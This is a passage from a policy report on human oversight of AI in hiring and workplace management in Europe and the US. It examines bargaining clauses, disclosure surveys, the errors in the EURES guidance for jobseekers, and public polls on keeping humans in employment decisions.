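The project's partners want sectoral and company agreements to include clauses on AI in high-risk areas by 2030. The clauses would cover a joint impact assessment before a system starts, human oversight, transparency, training, and a right to an explanation and to contest decisions. They would also cover biometric and emotional monitoring and psychological risks. Bulgaria's Independent Teachers' Union goes further and proposes banning AI from making final decisions on dismissals, demotions and the award of contracts.

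A clause that only reserves the final decision for a person would add little, since the insurer's recruiter already makes that decision in ninety seconds. The agreement could do more by naming who reviews a decision, setting a maximum number of files per hour, protecting reviewers who override the system, and requiring the employer to report how many results reviewers changed. Both sides could check all of these from ordinary records. The clauses that TransFormWork 2 recommends include none of these measures, although "human oversight" is broad enough to cover them.

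Bargaining can also address problems that reviewers cannot. Social Europe notes that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or put workers under excessive pressure. A manager checking for errors might find none, as with the Swedish drivers' schedules, but a union that negotiated the targets would know what the employees thought of them.

### What smaller companies lack

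Small companies use AI much less than large ones. In Bulgaria, 5.5% of enterprises with 10 to 49 employees used it in 2024, compared with 20.2% of those with 250 or more. Small companies are also less likely to have a works council or union that would ask questions, or a lawyer who keeps up with the rules. In the Romanian media sector, where many workplaces are very small, informal conversations often replaced formal consultation, and some respondents had to teach themselves to use the tools.

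An employer that gets its hiring software from a vendor also depends on the vendor to explain it. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease their hiring tools, and that neither they nor the auditors they hire typically have access to the model's inner workings and training data. A large employer can make this access a condition of a contract worth millions, but a company with thirty employees usually has to accept the standard terms. If the tool performs badly on applicants with foreign qualifications, even a conscientious owner of such a company may never find out.

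Small companies may also find it difficult to separate oversight roles. In the interview example from Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers each watched for different faults. In a small company, the owner may choose the software, read the scores and answer the complaints, which leaves nobody else to notice if the owner has stopped opening the low-scoring applications.

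But small companies have the big advantage of receiving fewer applications. An owner with 40 applicants can read every CV in two hours, at three minutes each, and usually knows the job well enough to recognise a good candidate the software ranked last.

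## What workers and job applicants know

When an employer misses a mistake, correcting it depends on the affected person knowing enough to object. Surveys often fail to separate four things: knowing that an employer uses AI, having been told about it by the employer, knowing one's rights, and wanting a person to be involved. A claims handler at an insurer, for example, may know that software counts his closed claims because he sees the figure every Monday, although nobody has explained it to him. He may want his manager to decide his bonus but not know that he can contest anything. An applicant for the same job may not even know that the software exists.

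### Knowing that software is in use

In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people, 62% of those in work in the EU said they were aware of how their employer used digital technologies, including AI, to manage staff, and 33% said they were unaware (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work*, 2025).

The 62% is a poor measure of how many people know about AI. The interviewers' definition of digital technologies included smartphones, laptops and video conferencing. They also asked how aware people were of "the use that your employer makes" of such technology, which assumes that the employer uses it. Employees whose workplace used none had no obvious answer to give, and only 4% volunteered that this was the case. Awareness was higher among managers (74%) than among manual workers (53%).

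An older survey, reported in Holubová's *Algorithmic Management* (2022), collected answers from 1,395 workers about specific tools. UNI Europa, the European federation of service unions, reached them through its members in January and February 2022. On average, 34% said their employer certainly or probably used a given tool, 34% said it certainly or probably did not, and 32% chose "I am not aware of such a tool being used". UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* described the last group as "left in the dark".

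The three thirds are averages across 11 tools, based on the 1,158 workers who answered that question, so the same person could be sure about one tool and ignorant of another. The last answer is also ambiguous, because someone who believes there is no such tool could choose it too.

The results for individual tools are more informative. Only 27% of respondents chose "not aware" for customer ratings, compared with 42% for software that screens CVs. Employees see their ratings regularly but encounter hiring software once, if at all. The respondents should have known more than most workers, since 94% belonged to a union and about half of those were union representatives. The survey predates ChatGPT and a third of the respondents worked in Italy, so we can't use it to estimate awareness today. But it suggests that even well-connected employees often can't tell whether their employer screens applicants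 with software.

### What employers tell people

*Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on notices. In November 2023 the researchers surveyed 4,024 people in the EU, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey through Prolific, the website that also supplied the volunteers for the American hiring experiment. They asked whether people had been informed about AI when they dealt with it in recruitment or at work. In response, 45.7% said yes, 27.2% said no and 27.1% said they did not remember.

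They then asked the 1,837 people who had said yes what the information covered.

| What the information covered | People | Share of all 4,024 | Share of the 1,837 informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the employer used AI | 1,298 | 32% | 71% |
| How it would use their personal data | 1,112 | 28% | 61% |
| How the AI application was used | 877 | 22% | 48% |
| That they could ask for more information | 423 | 11% | 23% |
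| That they could object to processing without a human | 344 | 9% | 19% |

The last row matters most for human oversight. Only 344 people who dealt with AI had learned from a notice that they could object. They are 8.6% of everyone in the survey and 18.7% of those who had received any information. The 18.7% measures how often notices mentioned objecting, so it would not change if employers sent the same notices to twice as many people. The 8.6% would double, because it also depends on how many people receive a notice.

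Neither figure measures how often the law was broken. The GDPR's rights against solely automated decisions don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so some notices didn't need to mention them. The figures also depend on memory, and some people will have skimmed or forgotten a notice they received.

Job applicants seem to hear much less about the use of AI than employees do. Tables in the study by Rigotti and colleagues imply that roughly 54% of people who had dealt with AI only at work remembered receiving information about it, compared with roughly 22% of those who had dealt with it only in recruitment. Rigotti and colleagues instead report that, of the respondents who remembered being informed, 86% had dealt with AI only at work and 14% only in recruitment, which they describe as higher awareness in the workplace. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the sample contained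 about two and a half times as many people from the workplace group.

That is still a large difference. An employer has months to explain a system to its staff, and may have a works council or union asking about it, whereas an applicant may exchange only two e-mails with the company. Yet applicants gave away more information. In the study's statistical model, they were asked about 3.75 of ten ordinary topics, such as education and work experience, compared with 2.5 for workers. Both groups were asked about roughly one of ten sensitive topics, such as health or religion.

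By the same kind of calculation, about 52% of men were informed, compared with 40% of women and people of other genders. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that people may differ in what they count as AI or what they remember, so the gap does not necessarily mean that employers tell women less.

Of the participants, 86% were under 40 and about 71% had a degree. The researchers chose a young, highly educated sample because such people are more likely to look for work online and to have jobs where AI is common. Paid survey volunteers are also used to reading consent forms. Older people with less schooling would probably remember fewer notices, though they may also encounter fewer of these systems.

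People can also report only on AI they have noticed. Rigotti and colleagues did not define AI and used familiar examples such as LinkedIn. An applicant who didn't know that a CV ranker had rejected them might think of LinkedIn, remember its privacy notice and answer yes. The share of applicants who hear about the software used to assess them could therefore be well below 22%. The answers are also three years old, from before the AI Act became law.

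The European Commission's 2024 Eurobarometer survey avoids some of these weaknesses because it covered people of all ages and levels of education. It found that 49% of those in work had heard from their employer about digital technologies used to manage activities in the workplace. Only 18% had received a detailed explanation that included their rights. The comparable figure in the Prolific survey is 8.6%, not 18.7%, because the Eurobarometer figure is a share of everyone in work. The Eurobarometer question also didn't specify which rights, so an explanation that mentioned only access to personal data would have counted.

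Employers and managers reported slightly more disclosure, with 53% saying they had made sure staff knew and 22% saying they had given the detailed explanation. The gap was small overall, but in Finland 65% of workers said their employer had informed them, while only 41% of employers and managers said they had done so. Some managers may leave the task to the HR department and not know whether it was done.

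An American poll produced a far lower figure. According to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, a 2026 press release from the main US federation of trade unions, 7% of people in work said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, and 70% said it had not. The federation presents this as employers failing to meet workers' expectations, but the 70% includes people whose employers have no AI monitoring to disclose. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) that about half of the workers surveyed had an employer that used AI. Even if the 7% all came from that half, only about one in seven workers whose employers use AI would have been told about monitoring. Some of those employers, though, may use AI only for other things, such as drafting emails.

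### Which rights people have heard of

Surveys that ask people directly about their rights over automated decisions are hard to find. The closest is the European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a Eurobarometer survey of 27,524 people in March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply. It found that 41% had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, compared with 65% for the right to access their data. The right to have a say was the least known of the six rights in the survey, and more than a quarter of respondents had heard of none of them.

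The 41% probably overstates how many people could have used the right against an employer. The interviewers gave the example of an algorithm that decides on a loan, and someone who recognised the right from that example might not connect it with a job application. People who have heard of a right may also not know when it applies. Only one person in five said they knew which public authority protects their data, and complaints would normally go to that authority. However, the right may have become better known since then, after seven years of news about AI.

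Comparable surveys on the AI Act's employment rules are even harder to find and may not exist. TransFormWork 2 asked about awareness of the Act, but mainly among managers and union representatives. Interviewers could test understanding better by describing a situation and asking what the person could do about it. For example, they could ask, "A company's software rejects your application and nobody reads it. Can you demand that a person looks at it?" Someone who has heard of the GDPR might still misunderstand the law and answer "yes, always" or "no, never", both of which are wrong.

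### What EURES tells jobseekers

People who want to know their rights may turn to an official website such as that of EURES, the EU's network of employment services. On 27 August 2026, EURES published *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring*, naming the European Labour Authority and the Commission's employment department as authors. Several statements in it did not match the law on that date.

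| What EURES tells jobseekers | The law on 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employers' duties for AI in hiring started on 2 August 2026 | Wrong. They start on 2 December 2027 |
| Under the AI Act, no AI tool can make a final hiring decision without a qualified human | Wrong. The Act has no such rule, and the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions but allows exceptions |
| You have the right to know beforehand that the employer uses AI, and what for | Only partly. The AI Act's notice comes later, but the GDPR requires information about solely automated decisions and some national laws go further |
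| You have the right to ask for a human to review the decision | Only for some decisions, mainly solely automated ones |
| AI may not analyse your face, voice or body language in an interview | Broadly right if the aim is to infer emotions |
| You can find out what data the employer collects and often have it deleted | Right, under the GDPR |

The date was correct until the postponement, only a month before the article appeared, so an author working from older material could easily have missed the change. EURES also writes that using AI to infer personality traits and score people is banned. The AI Act bans inferring emotions at work, but it has no general ban on scoring an applicant's personality, and a tool that did so would normally be lawful but classed as high-risk.

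The statement about final hiring decisions is the most harmful mistake. A rejected applicant who believes it will assume that a qualified person has already considered her, and will see little point in asking for a review. If software alone rejected her, she may be giving up a right to that review. An applicant who relies on the wrong date and demands the AI Act's notice today will hear from the employer that the duty does not exist yet, and may then doubt the parts of the advice that were right.

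According to a disclaimer at the foot of the article, EURES content doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the Labour Authority or the Commission. Few jobseekers will read that far, and fewer will realise they should check the dates. The ICO's advice to British jobseekers shows that guidance on automatic rejection can be both short and accurate.

EURES also describes a jobseeker in Vienna who was interviewed by an AI that interrupted, mistook short pauses for the end of an answer, made errors in the transcript and responded to questions by reciting the company's "About Us" page. This applicant knew what had gone wrong and could have pointed a reviewer to the transcript, whereas someone rejected because a CV ranker misread a date would not know about the error.

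### What people want

In the AFL-CIO's poll, 95% of respondents said that a human, not a machine, should decide on hiring, firing and pay, according to Broadband Breakfast. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents and over 90% support for human oversight in employment decisions, while Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, reports that the federation asked 1,200 workers. The smaller number may count only respondents who were in work, but neither account explains the difference. With samples this large, it would hardly affect the result.

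The wording and the sponsor matter more. The AFL-CIO was testing support for its own programme on AI, and the statement that humans should decide included no trade-off, such as waiting six weeks for a person's answer when software could answer today. Support was lower in a poll of voters that the federation ran with the research group Data for Progress, where 79% backed human oversight, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. The AFL-CIO's own release gives agreement on oversight only as "above 72%". Differences in the questions and respondents probably explain most of the spread. All of these figures are clear majorities, but "95% of workers" is the highest of them.

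In the European Commission's 2024 survey, 74% of Europeans said a ban on fully automated decision-making would be important, including 40% who said it would be very important. The wording of this question also encouraged agreement. It presented the ban as one of several rules for "addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of technology at work, without mentioning any disadvantages or specifying which decisions the ban would cover.

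Another part of the survey is more useful because it asked about each use separately. Automatic dismissal was viewed negatively by 78% of respondents, and selecting applicants and assessing performance by 57% each. For allocating tasks and shifts, 49% were positive and 44% negative. People seem to object more strongly the more a decision can harm someone, and the Platform Work Directive draws roughly the same distinction. A ban on every fully automated decision would also prohibit the automatic shift allocation that about half of respondents viewed positively.

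The European Commission and European trade unions have used the same survey for opposite purposes. The Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), states that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. This seems to rest on the 53% who agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions there. Someone could believe the technology is capable of this and still want a person to decide. The unions' *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*, published by ETUC, bases its headline on the answers about rules. But the interviewers didn't ask about a directive, and a respondent who wanted more transparency might have been content with better enforcement of the GDPR.

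None of these polls asked how much human involvement people want. This is a serious gap, because most employers already say that a person decides. Most participants in the court experiments found even a minimal human review sufficient. If workers react the same way, an employer could satisfy nearly all of the 95% by having a recruiter click "approve all", provided the workers don't find out how little time the review took.

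### From knowing to asking

People who do not know that software played a part in a decision have no reason to ask for a human review. Oliver Roethig of UNI Europa says that workers also find it very hard to question decisions if they do not know how their employer assesses them. The law makes this worse for applicants, because their right to human intervention usually depends on how much a person was involved in the decision, which only the employer can see.

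There is little evidence on how many people use the right. In the European Commission's 2019 survey, 8% said they had exercised their right to a say in an automated decision, about a fifth of those who had heard of it. That would be more than 30 million people across the EU, which is hard to believe ten months after the GDPR took effect. Many respondents were probably counting other contacts, such as phoning a bank about a loan. There is no official figure to check this against, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires employers to publish how many people ask for a review or how many decisions change as a result.

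Suppose the insurer's software rejects 550 applicants and nobody reads their CVs. If 22% learn that AI was involved, and 19% of those 121 people also learn that they can object, 23 people know enough to ask for a review. If a fifth of them ask, the insurer receives about five requests. This estimate is rough, because the rates come from different surveys and some applicants will know their rights without a notice. But if one rejection in 15 is wrong, as in the earlier example, about 37 of the 550 are qualified. If the five requests came from applicants at random, probably none would come from a qualified one. Qualified applicants may be more willing to object, but most have no way of knowing that the software was wrong about them. Review on request is valuable to the person who asks for it, but it can't replace checking rejections before they go out.

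Applicants who ask whether anyone looked at their file may not get an answer either. The privacy campaign group noyb found that organisations had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the data access requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*. The figure is not specific to employers, and because noyb brings complaints against companies, the requests it sees may have been handled worse than average.

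Rigotti and colleagues argue that notices give the least protection to people in the situations where they most need it. A notice works only if the reader can understand it, weigh it up and act on it. Workers and applicants are short of time and have little bargaining power, and they may fear the consequences of objecting. The claims handler who contests his score has to take it up with the manager who will write his next appraisal. An applicant may worry that asking for a human assessment has made her look difficult. Of the people in their survey who answered a question about opting out of AI, 37% said they could and another 21% said they sometimes could, but Rigotti and colleagues did not ask whether they would have been afraid to do so.

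The argument is plausible, but Rigotti and colleagues draw it mainly from research on consent to data processing. Their survey does not test it, because they did not measure whether people who received a notice fared any better. The 2024 Eurobarometer offers some indirect support. Employers had informed 61% of managers but 42% of manual workers. The figure was 55% for people who had stayed in education until at least age 20, and 31% for those who had left by 15. People with less power at work are therefore less likely to receive the information in the first place.

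Rigotti and colleagues want employers to treat transparency as an ongoing conversation, explain their systems in person as well as in writing, and involve workers in designing them. Unions and their allies put more emphasis on bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written for a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI. A union representative can ask about scores on behalf of many workers without risking her own appraisal, but job applicants have no such representative.

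Notices can still help people who never act on them. A single employee can pass a notice to the works council, and a single applicant can send one to a regulator or campaign group. Any of these bodies can then ask about everyone affected. Uber's €825 million fine, for example, began with a complaint from a human rights organisation. Notices can serve this purpose even if most people ignore them, as long as they are specific enough for the few who use them.

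Better-timed notices would help the others. In 2019, only 13% of internet users said they read privacy statements in full, and most of the rest blamed the length. People who see a sentence about AI in an application form are thinking about the job and have no decision to contest yet. If the rejection e-mail included that sentence and named someone who can reopen the file, applicants would see it when they have a reason to read it. Colorado will require an explanation at that stage, and the AI Act lets European employers choose the same timing.
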